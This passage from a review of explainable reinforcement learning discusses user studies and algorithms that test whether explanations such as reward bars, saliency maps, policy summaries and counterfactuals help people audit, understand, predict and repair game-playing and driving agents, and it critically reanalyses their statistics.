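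The tree must also have mattered, because most of the bugs were errors in the agent's predictions, which a viewer can't see by watching the game. The evidence therefore suggests that the tree exposed the faults and the procedure helped people find more of them. Neither study varied the tree and the procedure at once, so we don't know whether the procedure would help as much with a saliency map or plain video.

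Even with both, participants earned less than a quarter of the available points, although the researchers had exaggerated most of the bugs. They had also chosen the two decision points and trimmed the trees so that every bug was in view. A real auditor would also have to find the right moments in the game. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual analytics to the procedure to help people assess agents in more complex environments.

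### Ranking six versions of an agent

A company with several versions of an agent may need to know which to release. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six agents from best to worst. The agents played a version of noughts and crosses in which a player needs four in a row on a nine-by-four board. The researchers trained one agent, then made the other five by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. They determined the correct ranking from a tournament in which each pair played 1,000 games.

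Participants chose which agents to watch and answered review questions after each game. The researchers dropped the prediction step and asked about whole games instead of single decisions. Three interactive charts showed how the agent had scored each square at each of its moves. The score was the agent's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing.

Two people ranked all six agents correctly. Of the 60 placements, 29 were exactly right and another 23 were off by one place. Guessing would get an average of 10 exactly right. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed the third-best and three the fourth. The third-best agent beat the fourth in just 526 of 1,000 games, so watching a few games between them would not reveal which was better.

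Dodge and colleagues propose using such rankings to measure an explanation's "resolution", meaning how similar two agents can be before people can no longer tell them apart. Their study doesn't measure how much the charts helped people rank the agents, because every participant had both the charts and the review questions and could see which agent won. The best agent beat the worst in 975 of 1,000 games, so the result of a single game would usually be enough to show which of those two was better. Separating these effects would have required one group that reviewed the games without charts and another that had the charts but no review questions.

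The tournament results also suggest that a single ranking can be misleading. The fourth agent beat the fifth in 592 of 1,000 games, but against an opponent that chose squares at random, the fifth won 81.4% of games and the fourth 73.0%. Against the third agent, the sixth won 222 of 1,000 games and the fifth won 87. An auditor who needs only a ranking would do better to run a tournament against the kinds of opponent the agent will face. Human reviewers could add more by identifying when and why an agent fails, but the task didn't measure this. Random noise in a network also may not resemble the faults that matter before release, such as a reliance on yellow jackets.

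### A causal diagram and sixteen answers

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, tested a different explanation, without a structured review. Their human study used MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. The explanation is a diagram of how quantities in a game affect one another. For example, if more barracks tend to lead to more ranged units, an arrow with a positive number on it points from barracks to ranged units. A local causal model is a diagram of this kind for one moment in a game.

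To build the diagrams, they fit a statistical model to recordings of the agent's games. It predicts how one quantity will change, given all the others. They then compare two predictions:

$$\text{effect} = f(1,x) - f(0,x)$$

Here $f$ is the fitted model and $x$ is the other quantities, held fixed. The 1 usually means that the possible cause is one standard deviation above its average, and the 0 that it is at its average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts the number of enemy heavy units will rise by 0.2 when the agent has an average number of ranged units and fall by 0.5 when it has one standard deviation more. The effect is then −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7. The method draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the model's estimates of the effect have the same sign.

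The Tug of War agent uses its tree to make decisions, but this agent doesn't use its diagram that way. Zhang and colleagues describe the diagram as a surrogate for the agent's behaviour that does not recover its internal reasoning. In a reduced version of MicroRTS, predictions based on local causal models matched the agent's actions 86.0% of the time.

Eight experienced strategy-game players answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. Each player answered different questions with and without a local causal model. They got 8 of 8 right with the model and 4 of 8 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistically powered comparisons. If each player gave one answer in each condition, an exact test on the paired answers gives a p-value of 0.125, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

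The control condition is also unclear. According to the main text, participants without the diagram could look back at earlier moments and see importance scores for each feature. The appendix mentions the current and earlier moments but not the scores. Participants with the diagram could not look back, so the two conditions differed in more than the diagram.

The questions may have favoured the diagram as well. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a diagram of what affects what nearly gives the answer. The test also covered only prediction, so it doesn't show that the diagram would help an auditor find a fault.

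## Do explanations help people understand an agent's strategy and predict its actions?

A passenger in a self-driving car should have some idea of its goal and what it will do next, even if they may never need to find a fault in it. Researchers test this understanding by asking people to describe an agent's strategy, identify which goals it prioritizes, or predict its next action. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can be useless for another.

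### Choosing which moments to show

Most of an hour's driving reveals little about the driver. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that picks out the moments at which a bad choice would cost the agent most. It scores each moment by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the importance of state $s$. Suppose a car meets three situations in this order (all numbers invented):

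| Situation | Brake | Continue | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 5 | −20 | 25 |
| Cyclist and parked van | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Another red light | 5 | −19 | 24 |

If the summary has room for two clips, the algorithm first stores the red light and the cyclist. It then replaces the cyclist with the second red light, because it drops the least important clip whenever a new moment scores higher. The viewer sees two clips of the car stopping at red lights.

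A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new moment's score with that of the most similar moment already in the summary. The second red light scores 24 and the first scores 25, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the second and keeps the cyclist.

Amir and Amir tested the method on agents playing a version of Ms. Pac-Man. Each summary contained five clips from 50 games. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important moment to show what the choice led to. They made a good, a middling and a weak agent by varying the amount of training, and participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. Forty people took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second. Participants chose the better agent significantly more often with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips. Clips from the start of the agent's play, which are what someone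 would see if they watched until they ran out of time, gave the worst results. Diversity among the clips helped most when the two agents were of similar strength.

The importance score is based on the agent's own values, so it can miss situations the agent misjudges. Suppose the car has not learned to recognise cyclists in dark coats, and values braking behind one at 9 and continuing at 10. The importance is only 1, so the summary leaves out the moment an auditor most needs to see. HIGHLIGHTS is useful for understanding the agent's strategy, but it may hide what the agent has failed to learn.

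### Adding saliency maps to a summary

A summary shows what the agent does, and a saliency map is supposed to show what it is responding to, so the two might complement each other. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* with 134 people recruited online and three agents that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. One agent trained on the normal score. Another earned rewards only for eating power pills, which let Ms. Pac-Man briefly eat the ghosts. The third lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

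The Atari version has nine actions, some of which overlap, such as "left" and "up-left". The agents ignored some actions almost entirely, so the lowest action value was often arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore redefined importance as the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. This measure can miss dangerous situations. If a car can avoid a cyclist equally well by braking or by changing lanes, the gap is close to zero even though doing neither would cause a collision.

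Each participant saw one of four kinds of summary, with clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and with or without green saliency maps laid over the video. In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six that included power pills, ghosts and cherries. They gained a point for a correct object and could lose a point for a wrong one. In the second task, they chose which agent in each pair should play for them. The researchers hid the game score.

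| Clips shown | Object score, all three agents | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 70% |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Important clips helped people identify what mattered to the agents, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without the maps (p = 0.014, versus p = 0.18 with them). People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent close to 50% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

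The saliency maps produced no significant improvement on either task, and there is weak evidence that they did harm. The researchers tested only for improvements, and the drop from 1.5 to 0.73 gave p = 0.965. A test for a decline would therefore give roughly p = 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07.

The one hint of a benefit was that, among people who saw important clips, those who also had saliency maps described the agents' strategies somewhat better, scoring 2.13 on average compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088). Most of this gain came from people who wrote that the agent mainly attended to the area around Pac-Man. The maps' green patches were in that area, so participants could score points for this by describing the map.

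Fewer than a third of participants' justifications in the first task mentioned the maps. In a shorter version of the paper, Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps helped so little because they were hard to follow in a moving video and hard for non-experts to interpret. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

The maps may also be part of the problem. The method that produces them starts from the value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing that value among the parts that contributed to it. In a randomisation test like the one described earlier, the maps depended too little on the network's last layers. Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps do not distinguish between actions. Even a skilled reader could not have used them to learn why Pac-Man went left rather than right,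 so the study is weak evidence of what a better map might achieve.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition shows instead what the agent expects to gain, as in the earlier table for the car and the cyclist. To produce such a table, the agent learns a separate action value for each kind of reward:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a') - Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

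Here $c$ is the kind of reward, $r_c$ is the amount of it that the agent has just received, and $a'$ is the action it takes next. Suppose the car continues, finds the cyclist in front of it and then brakes hard. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and invented numbers, the experience gives these new values for "continue":

| Kind of reward | Received now | Expected from braking hard | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
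| Progress | 1 | 4 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
| Comfort | 0 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Safety | 0 | −5 | −4.5 |
| Total | 1 | −3 | −1.7 |

The parts add up to the total because every row assumes the same next action. The agent then chooses the action with the highest total, so the bars show the numbers it used to choose. But those numbers can still be wrong predictions of the future, and the first large user study of the bars found an example.

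### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which an agent must attack something in one of four quarters of a map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself and its allies. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and weren't studying computer science. Some saw reward bars, some saliency maps and some both, while a control group saw only the game and the score.

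The researchers made these saliency maps by changing a meaningful property of an object, rather than blurring the screen, and measuring the effect on each reward bar. For instance, they turned a friend into an enemy or altered an object's health by 30%. Each property, such as health, size, or whether the object was a friend or enemy, had its own map.

Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score.

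People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both to improve significantly on having no explanation. This doesn't show that both together are better than either one alone, which would require comparing the combined group directly with the other two. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, wrote better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was less conclusive (p = 0.086).

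The descriptions also differed in content. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps. The maps may have helped people notice this, but about half of all participants saw them, so a split at least this uneven in their favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

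The most interesting difference concerned an error in the agent's values that nobody had planted. The agent's reward bars showed a large expected loss from harming allies, even for attacks on enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes explored by acting at random, which included attacking its own side, and its values still included the risk of such accidents after the exploration had stopped. Eight people noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers call it, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This is a modest success, since about 50 other people saw the same bars and didn't mention it.

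### Reward bars and policy summaries

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone still has to choose which decisions to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) repeated the design of the earlier Pac-Man study, replacing saliency maps with reward bars. Participants saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars. After excluding people who were inattentive or answered too quickly, the researchers had 127 participants in a highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study.

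The highway agents all earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane, but the relative sizes of these rewards differed between agents. One agent, named "Fast and Furious", got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them.

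Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both studies. Showing important moments instead of random ones helped only in Pac-Man, and only when participants saw no reward bars (p = 0.002). When participants did see reward bars, important moments gave no significant overall improvement over random ones.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless argue that the combination helped when an agent's preferences were close, and they report two examples:

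| Correct answers about | Random clips | Important clips | Random moments with bars | Important moments with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast and Furious" highway agent | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pac-Man agent with a slight preference for blue ghosts over normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The highway agent's figures are suggestive, but the margins of error for 44% and 55% overlap a good deal, and these were two examples out of seven agents. Even the best result in the Pac-Man row is no better than guessing among the three possible answers, which would be right a third of the time. The people who watched random clips did much worse than that, probably because an agent that constantly eats pills appears to favor them.

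The clear overall benefit of reward bars also needs some qualification. People without bars watched videos, while people with bars saw still images, so the groups differed in more than the bars. The task also suited the bars unusually well, because participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars show the expected amount of each reward. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may have been too good. In the Pac-Man study, they decided which answers were correct using the agents' action values as well as their behaviour, so the bars gave participants some of the information used for marking.

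Septon and colleagues write that their agents updated the value for each kind of reward individually. If this means that each value was calculated assuming the next action that was best for that kind of reward, the bars could show both the progress expected from driving on and the safety expected from braking, although the car can't have both. The agent would still choose by adding up the bars, so they would explain its choice correctly but forecast its future poorly.

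### Showing the action not taken

Reward bars show an action's expected rewards, but not what the action leads to on the road. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which shows the agent's actual path alongside the path it would have taken after a different choice. To generate the alternative path, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once, then follow its normal policy for seven steps. In the highway videos, a red rectangle represents the alternative car, which starts in the same place as the actual car and then moves away from it.

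The method picks moments by comparing the agent's value estimates for the situations at the end of these two paths. If the estimates are 20 for the actual path and 14 for the alternative (invented numbers), the moment has an importance of 6. The researchers first tried the gap between action values, as in HIGHLIGHTS, but the car tended to undo the forced action immediately, so the two videos looked almost the same.

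Participants saw four moments from each of three agents driving on a highway and judged which of two rewards each agent prioritized. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation or a plain summary. In the second, 49 people each saw every type of explanation but no plain summary.

| Correct answers | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31% | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 42% | 40% |
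| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Everyone in the second study saw the combination last, so practice could account for some of the gain. The first study did not have this problem, and its result was almost the same.

Amitai and colleagues think the two explanations complement each other, because the bars show why the agent prefers an action and the video shows what difference the action makes. This is plausible, but the combined display seems to have added more than the video. It had bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, whereas the reward-only condition had bars only for the chosen action. A bar of 10 for progress means little until one sees that the other action offers 7. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from the second set of bars. A group with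 both sets of bars and no video would have shown whether it did.

It is also unclear how good scores of 42% and 45% are. Amitai and colleagues describe both explanations as better than random guessing, but their sample question names only two rewards, and guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Their claim can be true only if participants had at least one more option, such as the "indifferent" answer in the earlier highway study.

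Participants didn't prefer the display that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the alternative outcomes first, although participants gave the fewest correct answers with those. In the first study, the plain summary had the highest average satisfaction rating and the lowest accuracy, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. A company that chose explanations by customer preference would probably have picked a less helpful one.

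The choice of moments mattered here too. When the researchers repeated the study with randomly chosen moments, all the explanations helped for informative moments, with no significant difference between them. For less informative moments, people did worse than a coin toss with either explanation alone, and only the combination helped.

### Predicting the next action

A person can know that an agent prefers speed to lane changes and still not know what it will do in the next two seconds. Anderson and colleagues' study of 14 decisions shows that predicting an agent's actions is hard, and that the results depend heavily on which situations are chosen.

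The participants predicted each decision before seeing its explanation, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new map. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without explanations, so explanations were hardly needed. At others, the agent acted against people's intuitions, and every group did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. In one, the agent attacked an enemy fort elsewhere on the map when an enemy tank was threatening an ally. Most people expected it to attack the tank, and only 19 predicted the right target. Thirteen of those 19 had seen reward bars, so the bars may have helped a little. In another, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly.

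People can score below chance when they apply a sensible rule, such as finishing off the weakest enemy, but the agent follows a different one. These errors are more informative than random ones because they show what people wrongly believe about the agent. Averaging over all 14 decisions would hide this because the easy and counter-intuitive cases would largely cancel out.

At three decisions, the participants with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. One control participant correctly predicted an attack because the target had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". A participant with both explanations considered the agent's own health, then friends and enemies, then enemy health, and chose the wrong target. The control participant's answer received full marks, even though the rule behind it may have had little to do with how the agent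 chose.

The group that wrote the best descriptions of the agent's strategy was sometimes the worst at predicting its moves. One reason is workload. At every decision, people with both explanations needed more extra time than the sum of what each explanation added on its own. They ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also measured workload with a standard questionnaire and found the combination disproportionately demanding.

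Another reason is that someone may understand a strategy correctly and still be unable to predict the next action. Suppose a car values braking at 6.0 and slowing gently at 5.9. A passenger who knows that it is trading progress against safety understands it well, but can't be expected to know which of the two it will choose. If the passenger guesses slowing gently, a prediction test counts that as wrong, just as it would a guess that the car would accelerate. A fairer test would give credit for ruling out the bad actions, or leave out decisions where the top values are nearly equal.

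*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour about as well from plain screenshots as from saliency maps, which marked the objects affecting its decision. When an agent plays much as a person would, a screenshot is enough, because people can ask themselves what they would do.

Someone sitting in a self-driving car can also use that shortcut. A driver who assumes that the car will brake where she would will usually be right, and she needs an explanation mainly when that assumption is wrong. In Anderson's experiment, none of the explanations helped people predict the counter-intuitive decisions better than chance.

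## Do explanations help anyone repair a faulty agent?

In the clearest repair so far, researchers corrected the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle, but they had also designed the agent. The evidence on people who did not design the agent comes mainly from two small studies. Other researchers have fed explanations directly into algorithms that correct or retrain the agent, instead of showing them to people.

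### Learning from crashes

Telling someone that a car would not have crashed in the left lane is useless if another vehicle was there. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore searches for a different sequence of actions that the car could have taken. On a simulated highway, its algorithm changes some of the five actions before a crash and replays the scene with the other cars behaving as before. It keeps only alternatives that avoid the crash, and favours those that change few actions, change them late, and still work when the other cars behave differently.

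The agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 test drives, and the algorithm found an alternative for 89% of the crashes. On average, these alternatives also worked in 85% of simulated traffic variations.

Gajcin and Dusparic then recruited 60 people online and split them into two groups. Everyone studied ten crashes with explanations showing which actions to change, but only one group also saw what the car should have done instead. Participants then watched new crashes without explanations, said which earlier action was responsible, and chose a correction. They were tested on ten questions, one of which was excluded because of a display error.

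| Correct answers | Shown the alternative actions | Shown only which actions to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the responsible action | 42.59% (115 of 270) | 42.22% (114 of 270) |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% (46 of 270) | 18.5% (50 of 270) |

The counts are based on an assumed 30 people in each group, which fits the published percentages. On the first question, the groups differed by one answer. On the second, the people who had seen worked corrections did slightly worse, but not significantly.

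These participants nevertheless rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because it could lead people to rely on a system they don't understand. But the evidence for higher confidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested eight ratings and none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

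The paper attributes the poor results to an overly complex task. Participants had to connect several actions and situations with an outcome, and counterfactuals alone may not be enough for non-experts, though experts might do better. This is plausible, but the test was also harder than a developer's usual task. Participants had no explanation of the crash they were trying to correct, so the test measured whether they had learned a general lesson from ten other crashes. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

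Even a perfect score would not have shown that anyone could repair the agent. Someone who knows that the car should have slowed down may not know why it didn't, or how to make it slow down next time.

### Non-experts repair Super Mario

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, let people change the policy itself. They asked 13 students and staff members, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, to repair an agent that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The agent had learned on the game's first level, and the researchers built a new level that made it fail in three places. The agent ran into enemies when there were coins above it. When it tried to stomp on an enemy beneath a platform, it hit the platform and died. When it met an enemy stuck between a pipe and a platform, it jumped in circles forever.

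Participants could pause the game and ask why the agent had done something, or why it hadn't done something else. The answers followed a template. One answer might be that the agent was running right to make progress, because the nearest enemy was far ahead and a nearby square was empty. To repair the agent, participants edited the same template, for example by changing the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy".

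The system then trained the agent in situations that matched the description. The agent started with the suggested action and earned reward only for reaching the suggested goal. After three successes, the system applied what it had learned to every situation that matched the description. This took between 5 and 30 seconds.

Twelve of the 13 participants got the agent through the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers trained eight new agents with different rewards, which took between three and seven hours. Six of these agents still ran into enemies below coins but had neither of the other two faults, and the remaining two had all three.

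Non-experts can therefore repair a game agent if they have the right tool. It is unclear how much the explanations helped, because every participant had both the explanations and the editor. All 13 had played the game before, so they hardly needed an explanation to know that Mario should avoid enemies. Most said the action and the goal, where they gave their own instructions, were the most useful parts of the template. But nine preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions, and the most popular part of the answers was what would have to be different for the agent to do what they suggested. The explanations may have helped some people word their corrections.

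The repairs also don't show that participants knew what was wrong with the agent, because a participant could fix any of the three faults by telling Mario to jump, without knowing its cause. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi believe that an inaccurate model of the game caused the first fault and badly chosen rewards caused the other two, but say they need a better way to establish the causes.

### Making a policy follow its own rules

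An algorithm can also use an explanation to correct an agent. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) describe LEGIBLE, a method that looks for good decisions that a policy makes in some situations but not in similar ones.

LEGIBLE first records the policy over 600 episodes and extracts rules that describe its choices. Some rules state what the agent does, and others what it avoids. The method keeps a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of situations. One rule from a Pac-Man agent was:

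$$\text{avoid north} \leftarrow \text{no food to the north} \wedge \text{wall to the north}$$

LEGIBLE then extends the rule using symmetries that a person has supplied. If walking into a wall to the north is pointless, so is walking into one to the east, south or west. In the driving tasks, LEGIBLE uses a rule about changing to the left lane to derive one about changing to the right, and a rule about one nearby car to derive rules about the others.

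Finally, LEGIBLE tests each set of extended rules by enforcing it while the agent plays. If exactly one rule prescribes an action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, LEGIBLE blocks the actions that the rules say to avoid, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Suppose the Q-values for north, east and south are 4, 7 and 5, and a rule blocks east because there is a wall there. The agent then goes south. If enforcing the rules significantly raises the reward, LEGIBLE has found a weakness in the policy. It then combines the rule sets that work well together, without changing the network itself.

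Tappler and colleagues tested this on six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks. The table shows the average reward in the driving tasks and how often a set of rules exposed a weakness. The random rules were similar in length to the extracted rules and used values taken from them, but ignored the symmetries.

| Driving task | Original policy | Trained twice as long | With rules | Weakness found, extended rules | Weakness found, random rules |
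|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 5% | 14% |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 12% | 20% |
| Merge | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 11% | 6% |

The rules raised the reward in every task, and they helped more than training for twice as long. Tappler and colleagues put the largest gain at 273%, a figure that Rachum and colleagues repeat, but the averages for highway-fast give a gain of 303%. The difference may come from averaging the percentage gains of the five policies that Tappler and colleagues trained for each task. The gains varied widely, and the reward in the intersection task rose by only about 10%.

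It is less certain that the gains came from explaining the policy. In three of the five driving tasks, random rules exposed weaknesses more often than the extended rules. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not fit those tasks well, or that the policies had other kinds of faults. They did not report the reward from combining the best random rules, which would have shown how much the extracted rules added. They also reported only total reward for these tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer crashes.

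One advantage of the rules is that a developer can read what the method enforces and where. In the most interesting case, they helped the researchers diagnose why Pac-Man agents trained with an algorithm called PPO chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. These agents' rules mentioned ghosts about as often as those of agents trained with a form of Q-learning, but rarely mentioned whether a ghost was vulnerable. This plausibly explains the recklessness, but the researchers didn't test it with a repair, and they say that enforcing rules doesn't work well for PPO agents. They also didn't test human understanding in the experiments that produced LEGIBLE's largest improvements.

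### Retraining from critical steps

D'BEAST traces a driving decision back to mistakes in training but doesn't repair the agent. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to decide where to start new training for agents that have stopped improving.

The explanation comes from a second network, called a mask, which can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. The mask learns by collecting this reward:

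$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha m_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the agent's ordinary reward, $m_t$ is 1 if the mask randomises the action and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is a small bonus. The mask therefore learns to randomise actions as often as it can without losing much of the agent's reward. On an empty road, a moment of random steering may barely reduce the reward. If it would cause a crash while the car is crossing a line of traffic, the mask learns not to randomise that step. The steps it is least likely to randomise count as critical.

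RICE then resumes training, starting some episodes at the usual point and others at a critical step from one of the agent's own runs. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it doesn't just repeat its old behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks. In the driving task, a car had to cross traffic in the MetaDrive simulator and reach its destination.

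| Further training | Where episodes started | Average reward (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.30 (2.25) |
| Ordinary | Usual start | 13.37 (3.10) |
| From critical steps only | Critical steps | 7.62 (1.77) |
| RICE with random steps | Usual start and random steps | 11.72 (1.77) |
| RICE | Usual start and critical steps | 17.03 (1.65) |

The comparison with random steps matters most because only the explanation differs. Rewards reached 17.03 with steps chosen by the mask and 11.72 with random steps. This is better evidence that the explanation itself contributed than LEGIBLE or the Super Mario study provides.

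But training that started only from the same critical steps reduced the reward to 7.62, below that of the original agent. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent practises a few difficult moments and gets worse elsewhere. That version also lacked the bonus for exploring. A poor result after a repair may therefore be due more to how someone used the explanation than to the explanation itself.

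The critical steps show where something important happens, but not what the agent is doing wrong there, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may even be acting correctly. An algorithm can cope with this by practising each step many times and keeping whatever earns more reward. The participants in the ACTER study also learned which actions mattered, but they had only ten examples and could not test a correction. RICE needs a simulator that can restart from any step, so a developer could not use it directly on a car on the road.

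### Switching to a safer policy

A third approach leaves the faulty policy in place and overrides it when it seems dangerous. *xSRL*, by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, estimates each action's future reward and future risk of breaking a safety rule, and displays both on a graph that summarises the agent's behaviour. If an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses a different action.

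They tested this on a navigation task and a maze, in which an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. To look for weaknesses, they forced the agent to take harmful actions in situations that the graph marked as risky. Interfering in half of these situations reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. Agents patched with the safety policy withstood these attacks better. But the patch needs only the risk estimate, so it would work just as well if nobody looked at the graph.

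Shefin and colleagues also recruited 270 people and asked them, among other things, whether the original or the patched agent was safer. The participants weren't asked to repair anything. With the full explanation, 70% to 90% answered correctly, depending on the patch. Results were similar with an earlier type of graph that lacked the two values, at 80% to 90%. The risk estimates were therefore useful for repairing the agent but didn't clearly help people see that the repair had worked.

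The graph was also less accurate for the repaired agents, which would make it a less reliable guide for a developer checking the repair. It predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions when that agent was not under attack, but only about a third of the actions of agents with a separate safety policy.

### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

These results can't show which kind of explanation is best for repair, because the agents, faults and repair methods all differed. EvalXRL, the benchmark that Rachum and colleagues propose, would hold the faults constant and compare the methods directly. The language model that makes the repairs can read the agent's code, run experiments and retrain the agent, and it has one explanation method that it can use as often as its budget allows. A separate program then scores the repair:

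$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

$P_{\text{after}}$ is the performance of the repaired agent, $P_{\text{broken}}$ that of the faulty one, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent that never had the fault. In an invented example, the clean agent averages 80 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 65. The score is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.75, so the repair recovered three-quarters of the lost performance.

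A capable coding model might have achieved much of that without an explanation, so EvalXRL includes a baseline without one. If the model reaches 56 points on its own, the baseline score is 36/60 = 0.6, and the explanation's contribution is only the difference of 0.15. The Super Mario study did not include this comparison.

In another control, the model gets a plain description of the fault. If it then scores 0.9, the missing 0.1 comes from the difficulty of carrying out the repair, since the model no longer has to find the cause. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault, because reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run.

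The researchers expect at least one explanation method to do harm, so that the model repairs some fault less well with it than without it. This could happen when an explanation is accurate but doesn't identify the cause of the fault. For example, a saliency map might correctly show that a car responds to yellow jackets, when it actually brakes late because of a badly chosen discount factor. A developer could then spend days collecting scenes with dark coats. The main score can hide severe harm because it counts any negative result as zero. If the agent ends up at 14 points, for instance, the formula gives −0.1, so the researchers will also report the score before negative values are set to zero.

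EvalXRL is a design and has no results. Its planned environments are a small treasure-hunting grid, a data-centre cooling system and a set of traffic lights, with no driving or Atari games. The planted faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, an agent trained on summer weather that has to work in winter, and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A coding model might notice the last fault just by reading the training code, and the baseline should show when that happens.

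By design, the benchmark doesn't require the model to name the cause of a fault. This avoids arguments over whether a diagnosis is close enough, but Rachum and colleagues accept that a method could raise the score without any understanding of the fault. Calculating the score also requires a fault-free version of the agent, which exists for a planted fault but usually not for a real one. RICE raised a car's reward from 10.30 to 17.03, but without knowing what a fault-free version would have earned, we can't tell how much of the fault remains.

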